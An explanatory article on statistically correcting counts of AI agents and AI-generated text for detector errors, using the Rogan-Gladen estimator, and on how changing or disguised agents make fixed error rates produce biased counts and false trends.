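# Why fixed corrections for detector error fail as AI agents change or disguise themselves

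## How counts of AI agents are corrected for detector errors

An AI agent is software, driven by a language model, that acts by itself over several steps, for example by posting on a social network, browsing websites or committing code to a repository. Researchers who want to count the agents active on a platform rarely have a list of them, so they use a detector, which is any rule or classifier that labels an account, text, web session or code change as agent-made or human-made. Detectors miss some agents and flag some humans, so the number of flags usually differs from the number of agents. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. They measure how often a test errs in each direction and use those two error rates to correct the count. Researchers who count AI-made material have adopted this method for their detectors.

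The correction is only as accurate as the detector error rates it uses, which were measured for particular agents and people on one platform. Those rates may no longer hold if new models have appeared, operators have disguised their agents, or people have changed how they write.

### Who counts agents, and what they count

Some researchers count the accounts that AI agents run, for example on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post, while humans may watch. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) defines an agent account there as one whose posts and comments come from a process driven by a language model rather than from direct human operation, and reports over 25,000 such accounts in the first archived week. Much of the interest is in how agents interact with each other. *Interaction Theater* (2026) pools 3.5 million comments from 22,651 Moltbook agents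 and finds little evidence that they respond to one another's comments; they mostly comment independently below a post. To measure how often humans and agents interact on a platform they share, a researcher needs to label both parties to every exchange as human or agent.

Even on Moltbook, accounts are an awkward unit for counting agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 6,823 of 22,020 agents belonged to batches whose names shared a base but had different endings, the largest with 167 members. A few operators may therefore run many of the "agents".

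Other counts are of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They want the figure because people read the web and developers train the next language models on it. Estimates for single platforms vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier work that put the AI-generated share at around 2.5% of Reddit posts and roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. None of these numbers is strictly a count of agents, since a person can paste a chatbot's answer into a post. The same statistical correction applies to counts of text and counts of agents, but researchers have to be clear about which they are counting before they correct the count.

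In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on Python functions and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of those contributed by US developers by December 2024. They used this estimate to study how AI affects programmers' output. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) instead look for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and commits (recorded code changes) that list a known agent as an author. They found traces in 71.8% of 12,794 recent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, compared with 26.5% of 127,670 older ones. The same group's first count, *Agentic Much?* (2026), had estimated adoption at 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 projects.

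Such figures can affect policy. When the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science in October 2025, it cited a rise in machine-written submissions but gave no numbers. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) estimated the numbers and found that a larger share of review papers than of other papers was machine-written, but that there were almost six times as many machine-written non-review papers as machine-written review papers.

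### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Four quantities describe the problem. Prevalence is the true share of agents in the population. Apparent prevalence is the share of the population that the detector flags, before any correction. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of agents that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of humans that it leaves unflagged, so the false positive rate is one minus specificity.

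In this example, a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to agents and 9,000 to humans, so prevalence is 10%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the detector will on average sort the accounts as follows.

| | Agents | Humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The columns give sensitivity (900 of 1,000 agents flagged) and specificity (8,550 of 9,000 humans not flagged). The right-hand margin gives apparent prevalence, which is 13.5% (1,350 flags out of 10,000 accounts). A researcher who reported that figure would overstate the number of agents by more than a third, even though the detector labels 94.5% of all accounts correctly. This happens because humans outnumber agents nine to one, so a 5% error rate among humans produces more mistakes than a 10% error rate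 among agents.

Some researchers publish shares without correcting them for detector errors. Visokay and colleagues criticize a Pew Research Center study for this. The study reported the share of English-language pages that one detector flagged, so its figure includes any errors that detector made.

### Labelling one account and estimating a share

A moderator deciding whether to ban an account needs to know how likely a flag is to be right. This is the detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are agents. In the top row of the table, it is 900 of 1,350, or two in three. Precision depends on prevalence. If only 1% of the 10,000 accounts were agents, the same detector would flag 90 agents and 495 humans, and fewer than one flag in six would be right.

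Visokay and colleagues describe a case of this kind from October 2026. The Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and an estimate of how much fiction is machine-written could not settle whether this story was.

Someone who only wants to know the share of agents can tolerate many wrong labels if the error rates are known. Errors in opposite directions can even cancel out. If one third of the 10,000 accounts were agents, the detector in the example would miss about 333 agents and wrongly flag about 333 humans. Apparent prevalence would then equal true prevalence, even though about 667 accounts were mislabeled. The raw count is too high when true prevalence is below one third and too low when it is above.

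Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, treat estimating a share as a task of its own, which machine-learning researchers call prevalence estimation or quantification. Counting the items that score above a threshold is called "classify and count", and correcting that count for the classifier's errors is called "adjusted classify and count". Wu and Resnick give two reasons to distrust the uncorrected count. A score of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of the items with that score are positive, and the data being counted may differ from the classifier's training data.

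### Deriving the correction

Flags come from two places. Agents make up a share of the population equal to the prevalence, and the detector flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Humans make up the rest, and the detector flags a fraction of them equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two gives

apparent prevalence = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

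In the example this is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135. Collecting the terms that contain prevalence turns the equation into

apparent prevalence = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

which is a straight line. It starts at the false positive rate, because a platform with no agents at all still produces flags, and it ends at the sensitivity, where every account is an agent. For the detector in the example the line runs from 5% to 90%, and each additional percentage point of agents adds 0.85 points of flags. To get back from flags to agents, one subtracts the false positives that a population of humans alone would produce and divides by the slope:

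prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10. The correction recovers the true 10% without identifying which 450 of the flagged accounts belong to humans.

This formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*, credit the same estimator to Levy and Kass (1970).

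### What the estimator needs in order to work

The correction works only if the detector flags agents and humans at different rates. If sensitivity equals one minus specificity, the rates are the same, so the denominator is zero and the flags give no information about prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues note in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that estimates become very unstable as a test approaches that point, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

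If the two rates are right, the flagged share must also lie between the false positive rate and the sensitivity, apart from chance variation. If the detector in the example flagged only 4% of accounts, the formula would return −1.2%, which is impossible. In a sample of 10,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and a wrong rate would be a more likely one. This check is useful but weak, because any flagged share between 5% and 90% yields a corrected figure between 0 and 100%, whether or not the rates are right.

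Sample size also affects the corrected estimates. Ge and colleagues ran simulations using the values from the running example. When they tested 500 people at random from a population of 1,000, the corrected estimates averaged 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. When they tested ten people out of 100, the average rose to 11.4%. Some of the ten-person samples contained no positive results, which made the corrected estimates negative. The researchers set those estimates to zero, which raised the average. They also point out that the number of positives varies even when everyone is tested. For the 10,000 accounts, 1,350 flags is an average, and by their formula a typical run would differ from it by about 23.

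Measuring the error rates also introduces uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate them from a validation sample, a set of items whose true origin is known. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had found the test positive in 208 of 221 infected people and negative in 31 of 32 uninfected people, which gives a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on 32 people.

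Under their variance formula, the corrected 10% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points if the 10,000 accounts are a random sample from a larger platform and the researcher knows both rates exactly. The standard error rises to 1.7 points if the researcher estimates the rates from a validation sample of 200 agents and 200 humans, and nearly all of the increase again comes from estimating the rate for humans. A larger field sample does not reduce that part of the error.

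Finally, Edwards and colleagues require error rates to be transportable, meaning that a rate measured in one population also holds in the population under study. They suspect that a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity is the largest barrier to using the estimator.

### Where the two error rates come from

The manufacturer of a medical test often states its sensitivity and specificity, so Ge and colleagues treat both as known. These figures are less consistently available to people who count AI agents and AI-written text. Many use a classifier that somebody else built, such as Botometer, which finds automated social media accounts. Wu and Resnick note that these users can apply the classifier to new data but cannot inspect or change how it works.

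Elazar and Antoniak cite the company's own report of error rates below 1% for the commercial detector Pangram. They also found no false positives when they ran it on computer science papers from 2020–2022, before ChatGPT came into wide use. Their other method, Alpha, uses adjectives to estimate the machine-written share of a whole collection. Its estimates for the same early papers were 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers, and they entered these values into the Rogan-Gladen formula as false positive rates. They could not measure Alpha's sensitivity, because nobody knows which of the later papers a model wrote, so they assumed it was 100%. Alpha's corrected estimate for review papers in 2025 was 28.2%, while Pangram's uncorrected estimate was 43.3%.

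Checking flagged accounts by hand takes less work, but it supplies only part of what the formula needs. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports a search for coordinated inauthentic accounts on a platform for agents. Manual inspection confirmed 94% of 200 flagged accounts. The researchers had no labelled set to estimate how many such accounts the search had missed, and they advise reading their figure as a lower bound. In the running example, the same kind of check would reduce the 1,350 flags to the 900 true ones but still not count the 100 missed agents.

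Robbes and colleagues used rules for commits that found agent activity in 73.2% of recent projects with agent configuration files, listed or hidden. They assumed that the rules catch the same fraction of agent users among projects without such files, and scaled 1,510 detected projects up to about 2,062. This raised their overall estimate from 71.8% to about 76%. In effect, this is a Rogan-Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 1. Among older projects with configuration files, the rules found agent activity in only 64.7%.

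A fixed error-rate correction applies one sensitivity and one specificity, measured earlier or elsewhere, to every period and place. Using it means assuming that neither rate changes with the date, the platform or the kinds of agents present. Elazar and Antoniak state that their adjustment assumes the pattern of false positives stays stable over time. Visokay and colleagues checked a benchmark rate against the population they meant to study. They set their main detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written benchmark text. On webpages from before 2022, where almost every flag must be false, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language.

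## What must stay the same for borrowed error rates to hold

A researcher who has no labelled items from the platform under study has to borrow the detector's sensitivity and specificity from elsewhere. Epidemiologists often do the same. Balanos, Yiannoutsos and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data*, apply their method to people with HIV in East Africa who stop attending clinics. Some of these patients have died, but an unreported death appears in the clinic's records as a gap in care. Tracing a sample of the missing patients would show how often this happens, but tracing is costly, so the researchers take the misclassification probabilities from a separate study. Their method therefore assumes transportability, meaning that those probabilities also hold for the patients they are studying, and they propose a sensitivity analysis for cases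 in which that assumption fails.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature on transferring results between populations mostly lists what may go wrong and rarely states the conditions under which a transfer is valid. Researchers, they write, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". For a detector of AI agents, five premises are enough to justify borrowing:

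1. The detector has the same version and the same threshold as in the validation study.
2. The agent mix is the same, or the detector catches every type of agent equally often. The agent mix is the proportions in which different models, tools and degrees of disguise occur among the agents.
3. The humans are as easy to recognise as those in the validation sample.
4. Agents and their operators do not react to the detector.
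5. "Agent", the unit counted and the observation window mean the same in both populations.

If all five premises hold, the detector flags the same fraction of agents and the same fraction of humans as it did in the validation study, apart from chance. Only prevalence can then differ, and the Rogan-Gladen formula recovers it. The formula can still be right when a premise fails, if two changes offset each other, but a researcher cannot know this without measuring the error rates again.

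### The detector, the definition and the reaction

People who use someone else's detector may not notice when it changes. Wu and Resnick found that Perspective API, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, began to return much lower scores for many comments in May 2022. Error rates also depend on the detector's threshold. Raising it lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, so error rates measured at one threshold don't hold at another.

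Definitions of a bot can differ even when the software is identical. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cyborgs", accounts run partly by software, with a person stepping in when needed to avoid detection. Many detectors treat any partly automated account as a bot. If an evaluator labels cyborgs as human, each one that such a detector flags counts as a false positive. The resulting specificity is too low for a researcher who counts cyborgs as agents.

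The unit and observation window must stay the same because a detector has more chances to wrongly flag an account when it checks more of its posts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts, and a researcher labels an account as an agent if the detector flags any of its posts. If the errors are independent, the researcher will mislabel about 40% of humans who have written ten posts and 79% of those who have written thirty. The 5% rate for posts therefore can't be used as the error rate for accounts, and a rate measured on accounts over one week does not hold for accounts observed over a month.

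The fourth premise has no counterpart in most medical testing, since patients seldom try to test negative. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a related problem with cholesterol as a predictor of heart disease. Once researchers have established the link, drug companies start selling substances that lower cholesterol, and the population is no longer the one in which the link was first measured. Operators who learn that a detector relies on regular posting times can likewise randomise when their agents post.

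Moderation can change the population even if no operator reacts. In the running example, the detector flags 900 of 1,000 agents. If the platform removes those accounts and the remaining 100 do not change, the same detector will flag none of them when run again. Its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to zero because the platform has removed every agent the detector could detect.

### Sensitivity is an average over types of agent

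A detector usually catches some types of agent more often than others. Its overall sensitivity is therefore a weighted average, in which each type's weight is its share of the agents:

sensitivity = share of type 1 × sensitivity for type 1 + share of type 2 × sensitivity for type 2 + …

Suppose 80% of the agents in a validation sample run on an older language model, and the detector flags 95% of them. The other 20% run on a newer model, and the detector flags 70% of those. Overall sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, as in the running example. If the shares later reverse, sensitivity falls to 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.75, even though the detector is the same and agents on each model behave as before.

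With two types, the change in sensitivity equals the change in one type's share multiplied by the gap between the two detection rates. Here, a 60-percentage-point shift in share and a 25-point gap lower sensitivity by 15 points. If the detector caught both types equally often, changing the mix would not affect sensitivity, which is why the second premise includes equal detection rates as an alternative.

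Specificity depends in the same way on the mix of human writers. If 80% of the humans write informally and the detector flags 2.5% of them, while the other 20% write formulaic posts and it flags 15% of them, the overall false positive rate is 5%. If the formulaic group grows to 40% of the humans, the rate rises to 7.5% and specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.925.

Medical researchers call this problem covariate-dependent misclassification, meaning that error rates vary with characteristics of the people tested. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, model sensitivity and specificity as functions of these characteristics. They study heart attacks, which doctors misdiagnose at rates that differ by gender and age, and note that many researchers still assume constant error rates.

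Old validation data can still be useful after the mix of agents changes. Ross, Cole and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging External Validation Data*, show that error rates do not transfer directly if they depend on a characteristic whose distribution differs between the validation and study samples. One of their remedies is standardisation, which keeps each group's error rate but weights it by the group's share of the new population. In the example above, a researcher who knew that 80% of current agents used the newer model could calculate the new sensitivity of 0.75 from the old sample.

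That remedy requires the validation sample to contain every type present now. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) calls this condition common support and gives the example of a validation study whose oldest participant is fifty, which cannot supply error rates for a trial with older participants. The remedy also requires that no unobserved characteristic both affects the errors and differs between the samples. Agents that run on a language model released after the validation study violate common support. If they make up 30% of current agents, and the detector still catches 90% of the others, overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.63, if the detector misses all the new agents, to 0.93, if it catches them all.

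Standardising by the wrong characteristic can also mislead. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York. If the effect depends on age and the two cities differ in age, the researchers can reweight the age-specific effects. If they know only language proficiency, which they use as a stand-in for age, the right procedure depends on why proficiency differs. They should adjust if New Yorkers are older, but not if New Yorkers just acquire language skills earlier. The observed data are the same in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion rather than a statistical one. They write about treatment effects, but the same problem arises if someone reweights a detector's sensitivity by the name of the language model, because the name may stand in for the operator's instructions, which shape the text and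 may differ between platforms.

### Spectrum effects in medical tests

A medical test's error rates depend on who takes it. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that studies covering too narrow a range of sick or healthy people can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin give a hypothetical example in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016). One study evaluates a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another evaluates the same test in the general population, where 10% are infected, and finds 72% and 92%. At that prevalence, the hospital figures imply that a positive result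 is right 78% of the time, but it is right only half the time. A researcher who used the hospital figures to correct the share of positive tests in the general population would estimate a prevalence of 12.1% instead of the true 10%.

A validation sample for an agent detector can have the same defect as the hospital study. If researchers generate the agent texts with one tool and take the human texts from an old archive, the two groups are easier to tell apart than agents and humans on a live platform.

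Usher-Smith and colleagues also show that error rates can change with prevalence. In their simulations, each person has a true value on a continuous scale, disease begins at 7, and the test measures the value with some error. People close to 7 are the most likely to get a wrong result. When the researchers reduced prevalence by shifting the whole population downwards, a larger share of the remaining sick people were close to 7, so sensitivity fell, while specificity rose. With 20% of people diseased, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. In another simulated population with the same prevalence, where sick and healthy people formed two separate clusters, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%.

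Agents fit the second simulation if accounts are either clearly automated or clearly human. They fit the first if operators hand over a varying share of the work to software. In that case, a general increase in automation raises the prevalence of agents and also changes both error rates, but a fixed correction accounts only for the change in prevalence. Cresci and colleagues recommend scoring the degree of automation continuously instead of using a binary label, because accounts differ so much in how they use automation.

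Such effects are common in medicine but not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, one in three of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each additional percentage point of prevalence.

### Two different things can stay stable

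Many detectors give each item a score between 0 and 1, then apply a threshold. The scores allow estimates other than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Wu and Resnick sort these estimates by what must stay the same between the labelled data, which they call the base dataset, and the target dataset.

Some estimators assume that scores keep the same distribution among agents and the same distribution among humans, while the proportion of agents may change. Machine-learning researchers call this situation label shift or prior probability shift. Other estimators assume a stable calibration curve, which gives the share of agents among items with each score. A score of 0.7 then always corresponds to the same probability that an item is an agent, whatever the date or platform.

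Except in special cases, the score distributions and the calibration curve cannot both stay the same when prevalence changes. Suppose that a score of 0.7 is four times as common among agents as among humans. At a prevalence of 20%, there are four humans for every agent, so an account with that score is equally likely to be either. At 60%, there are three agents for every two humans, so the probability that the account is an agent rises to six in seven, or about 86%. The calibration curve has changed at that score even though the score distributions have not. The curve stays the same only at scores that just one class receives, so the conflict is smaller for detectors that separate the classes well.

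The Rogan-Gladen correction needs stable score distributions, at least in how much of each lies on either side of its threshold, because those shares determine its two error rates. Two other methods that Wu and Resnick discuss also rely on stable distributions. The mixture model finds the mix of the old agent and human distributions that best matches the current scores. Median sweep makes a separate estimate at each of many thresholds and takes the median. The probabilistic estimator instead needs a stable calibration curve, because it uses the old curve to convert each current score into a probability and then averages the probabilities.

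Which assumption is reasonable depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) recommends assuming label shift where the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Wu and Resnick contrast this with toxicity, where a comment's words cause readers to judge it toxic. The share of toxic comments for any given wording may then stay constant while the wording people use changes, which is called covariate shift.

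A calibration curve can change even under covariate shift, because very different items can receive the same score. Suppose short advertisements and long, polished essays both score 0.6, but agents write a larger share of the essays. If essays become more common, agents will have written a larger share of the items that score 0.6, even though the probability that an agent wrote a given kind of text is unchanged. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) concludes more generally that reducing the features to a simpler set, such as a score, can destroy the stability that held for the full set.

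Agents seem comparable to diseases, since the software that writes a post causes the post's features just as a disease causes symptoms. This supports a fixed correction based on stable score distributions, but only while the agent class stays the same. The label "agent" covers many different causes, including the model, the tools and the operator's instructions. If a newer model replaces an older one, agents still cause the features of their posts, but those features are different.

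When agents change but their share stays the same, the change is one form of what *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* calls concept shift. The term also covers cases where the same features come to indicate a different label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that estimating a share is generally harder under concept shift or covariate shift than under label shift, and often requires extra assumptions or domain knowledge.

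*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested estimation methods when the boundary between the positive and negative classes differed between the training and test data. Every method became less accurate as the difference grew, and all of them tended to overestimate prevalence when the boundary was lower in training. The equivalent for agents would be a study that counts only fully automated accounts but uses a detector trained to flag partly automated ones too. In some settings, a method's usual bias partly cancelled this error, which made the method look better than it was.

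Stable calibration curves may still suit some studies of agents. If the validation labels come from annotators who read a profile and decide whether it looks automated, the visible features cause the label. The estimate is then the share of accounts that annotators would call agents, which can differ from the share that software runs.

### What happens under the wrong assumption

Wu and Resnick simulated both kinds of stability with a strong and a weak classifier. In the runs with stable score distributions, 20% of items in the base dataset and 60% in the target dataset were positive. At a threshold of 0.5, these distributions imply a sensitivity of 99.4% for the strong classifier and 61.3% for the weak one, and a specificity of 89.1% for both. In the runs with a stable calibration curve, they fixed the curve and made high scores more frequent in the target dataset.

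Each dataset had 20,000 items. The researchers drew a labelled sample of up to 2,000 items from the base dataset, with at most 200 from each tenth of the score range. They then estimated prevalence in the target dataset with the mixture model, which assumes stable score distributions, and with the probabilistic estimator, which assumes a stable calibration curve. They repeated the estimation 1,000 times.

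| What was stable | Classifier | True prevalence, base | True prevalence, target | Mixture model | Probabilistic estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

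Even with the weak classifier, estimates were within about half a percentage point of the true prevalence when the estimator's assumption held. When it didn't, the probabilistic estimator was 36 points too low and the mixture model was 65 points too high. The probabilistic estimator's curve was fitted when only 20% of items were positive, so it gave low probabilities to scores that positives and negatives shared and missed most of the increase to 60%. In the last row, true prevalence hardly changed but scores rose sharply, and the mixture model could account for higher scores only by raising its estimate of prevalence. Because the weak classifier's scores were so similar for both classes, the model could match the observed distribution only by treating nearly every item as positive.

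The choice of assumption mattered in real data too. Wu and Resnick used labelled comments from August 2021 to estimate the share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for each week of 2022. Towards the end of the year, Twitter had a lower estimated share than Reddit under the assumption of stable score distributions, but a higher one under the assumption of a stable calibration curve. The gap between the two methods' estimates was much larger than the sampling error.

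As a partial check, Wu and Resnick suggest running both methods with two independent classifiers. If one method gives similar estimates with both classifiers, its assumption is more plausible. This check is weaker for agents, because two classifiers developed on the same generation of agents may miss the same new ones and agree on a wrong estimate.

### Whether a strong detector makes the assumptions harmless

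In the simulation, the strong classifier's largest error was 7.4 percentage points. Wu and Resnick conclude that greater predictive power makes estimates less sensitive to a wrong stability assumption, but this does not imply that an accurate enough detector removes the need to worry about transportability.

If a detector misses 1% of all agents in a validation sample, it can miss at most 5% of any type that makes up a fifth of them, because 5% of a fifth is 1%. Changes in the proportions of common, known types therefore cannot reduce its sensitivity much. But the detector could miss every agent of a type that makes up only 1% of these agents, and the sample puts no limit on its errors for a type that was absent.

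The simulated strong classifier was also strong in both datasets, because Wu and Resnick built it that way. On a real platform, researchers know a detector's strength only for the agents they tested it on. Suppose that the strong classifier's scores for humans stay the same, but new agents receive the scores that the weak classifier gave to positives. If the true prevalence is 60%, the detector will flag 41.1% of accounts at a threshold of 0.5. Correcting with the old sensitivity of 99.4% gives an estimated prevalence of 34%. A check for impossible values would not catch the error, because the flagged share is well within the range of 10.9% to 99.4% that the old error rates allow.

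The full set of scores might reveal a change. In this example, many accounts would score close to 0.5, where neither the old agents nor the humans often scored, so no mixture of the old distributions would fit well. A poor fit would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the agents or the humans. New agents whose scores resembled those of humans would not produce a poor fit.

High accuracy may come from features that do not transfer. Cresci and colleagues explain that each network of bots tends to have peculiarities that come from how it was created or what it is for. A detector trained on these peculiarities can achieve near-perfect results on held-out accounts from known networks and still fail on undiscovered ones. Cresci and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on held-out data as only a proxy for accuracy on unknown bots. The evidence can also be older than its publication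 date suggests, because the accounts in a dataset are probably a few years older than the dataset itself.

Unlabelled data from the target population cannot show whether borrowed error rates still hold. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) gives two conditions for carrying a model's measured performance over to a new population. The first is that every kind of case in the new population could also have occurred in the original study. Researchers can in principle check this by comparing features, although this is difficult when there are many. The second is that cases with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, which researchers cannot test without outcomes from the new one. For a count of agents, those outcomes are whether each current account is really run by an agent. Wu and Resnick therefore suggest labelling a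 second sample, drawn from one of the target datasets, to see which properties stayed the same.

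## How outdated error rates distort counts, trends and interaction estimates

When borrowed error rates no longer hold, the Rogan-Gladen formula usually still returns a plausible estimate. How far that estimate is from the truth depends on the true prevalence and on how much each error rate has changed.

### The estimate under old rates and new data

Let Se0 and Sp0 be the sensitivity and specificity that a researcher measured in the past, and Se1 and Sp1 the ones that apply now. The current rates determine how many accounts the detector flags:

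apparent prevalence = prevalence × (Se1 + Sp1 − 1) + (1 − Sp1).

The researcher, who has only the old rates, adds Sp0 − 1 to the flagged share and divides by Se0 + Sp0 − 1. The result is

corrected estimate = [prevalence × (Se1 + Sp1 − 1) + (Sp0 − Sp1)] / (Se0 + Sp0 − 1).

If neither rate has changed, this equals the true prevalence. Otherwise, the first term multiplies the true prevalence by the detector's current ability to separate agents from humans, divided by its old ability. The second term shifts the estimate by an amount that comes only from the change in specificity and does not depend on prevalence, so the shift appears even on a platform without agents.

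In the running example, the detector had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 10% of the 10,000 accounts belonged to agents. Suppose prevalence doubles to 20% and half the agents are now of a new type, which the detector catches only 30% of the time. Sensitivity falls to 0.60, the detector flags 16% of accounts, and the corrected estimate is 12.9%. If all the agents are of the new type, the detector flags 10% of accounts and the corrected estimate is 5.9%, about two fifths lower than before the number of agents doubled.

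A loss of specificity inflates the count instead. If prevalence stays at 10% and sensitivity at 0.90, but specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the estimate rises to 15.3%. With the same fall in specificity, the estimate for a platform with no agents would be 5.9%.

Sensitivity and specificity can change together, and the resulting errors can offset each other. If sensitivity falls to 0.70 and specificity to 0.90, the estimate is still exactly 20% when true prevalence is 20%, but it is 12.9% when true prevalence is 10%. A researcher who checked the estimate only at 20% would find it accurate, but would understate how much prevalence had grown since it was 10%.

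### Why specificity matters most when agents are rare

Subtracting the true prevalence from the corrected estimate gives the error:

error = [prevalence × (Se1 − Se0) − (1 − prevalence) × (Sp1 − Sp0)] / (Se0 + Sp0 − 1).

The formula weights the change in sensitivity by the share of agents and the change in specificity by the share of humans. Losing one percentage point of specificity therefore moves the estimate nine times as far as losing one point of sensitivity when prevalence is 10%, and 99 times as far when it is 1%. If only 1% of accounts are agents and specificity falls to 0.90, the estimate is 6.8%, nearly seven times the true share. A fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.30 would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.3%, which is a large relative error but only 0.7 percentage points.

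An increase in specificity can push the estimate below zero, because the researcher then subtracts more false positives than the detector produced. This happens whenever prevalence × (Se1 + Sp1 − 1) is smaller than Sp1 − Sp0. If specificity in the running example rises from 0.95 to 0.98 while sensitivity stays at 0.90, any true prevalence below 3.4% gives a negative estimate. A true prevalence of 1% comes out as −2.5%, and 3% as −0.4%. Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, so they would report zero both times and miss that prevalence had tripled.

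Replacing a negative value with zero also discards evidence that the old rates may be wrong. However, a fall in sensitivity rarely makes the estimate negative. If specificity is unchanged, this happens only when the detector flags a smaller share of agents than of humans. In the running example, the estimate would still be positive if the detector missed 94% of the agents.

### How a fixed correction creates false trends

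A fixed correction subtracts one constant from the flagged share in every period and divides the result by another. If the detector flags agents more often than humans, the corrected series therefore rises and falls with the raw series, so the correction cannot reverse a false trend. In the running example, it multiplies every change in the flagged share by 1.18 (one divided by 0.85).

The next table shows a gradual version of the earlier example. Prevalence doubles over five periods while the new type, which the detector catches 30% of the time, replaces the old one. Specificity stays at 0.95.

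| Period | True prevalence | New type's share of agents | Current sensitivity | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 0.90 | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% | 0.75 | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 50% | 0.60 | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 75% | 0.45 | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.30 | 10.0% | 5.9% |

The corrected series appears to level off and then decline, even though the number of agents grew in every period. Someone might attribute this pattern to a successful moderation policy or to waning interest in agents.

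Epidemiologists have met this problem in surveys that use antibody tests to estimate how many people have ever had COVID-19. Antibody levels fall after an infection, so a test's sensitivity to past infections depends on how long ago they occurred. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 seroassay sensitivity* (Owusu-Boaitey, Russell and colleagues, 2023) combined 76 studies of 50 antibody tests. Six months after diagnosis, average sensitivity ranged from 26% to 98%, depending on the kind of test, and 34% of the tests had fallen below three quarters of their originally stated sensitivity. In the kind that declined fastest, sensitivity fell from 84% after one month to 26% after six. A survey that used such a test at six months but corrected its results with the one-month figure would estimate less than a third of the true number of past infections, assuming the test gave no false positives.

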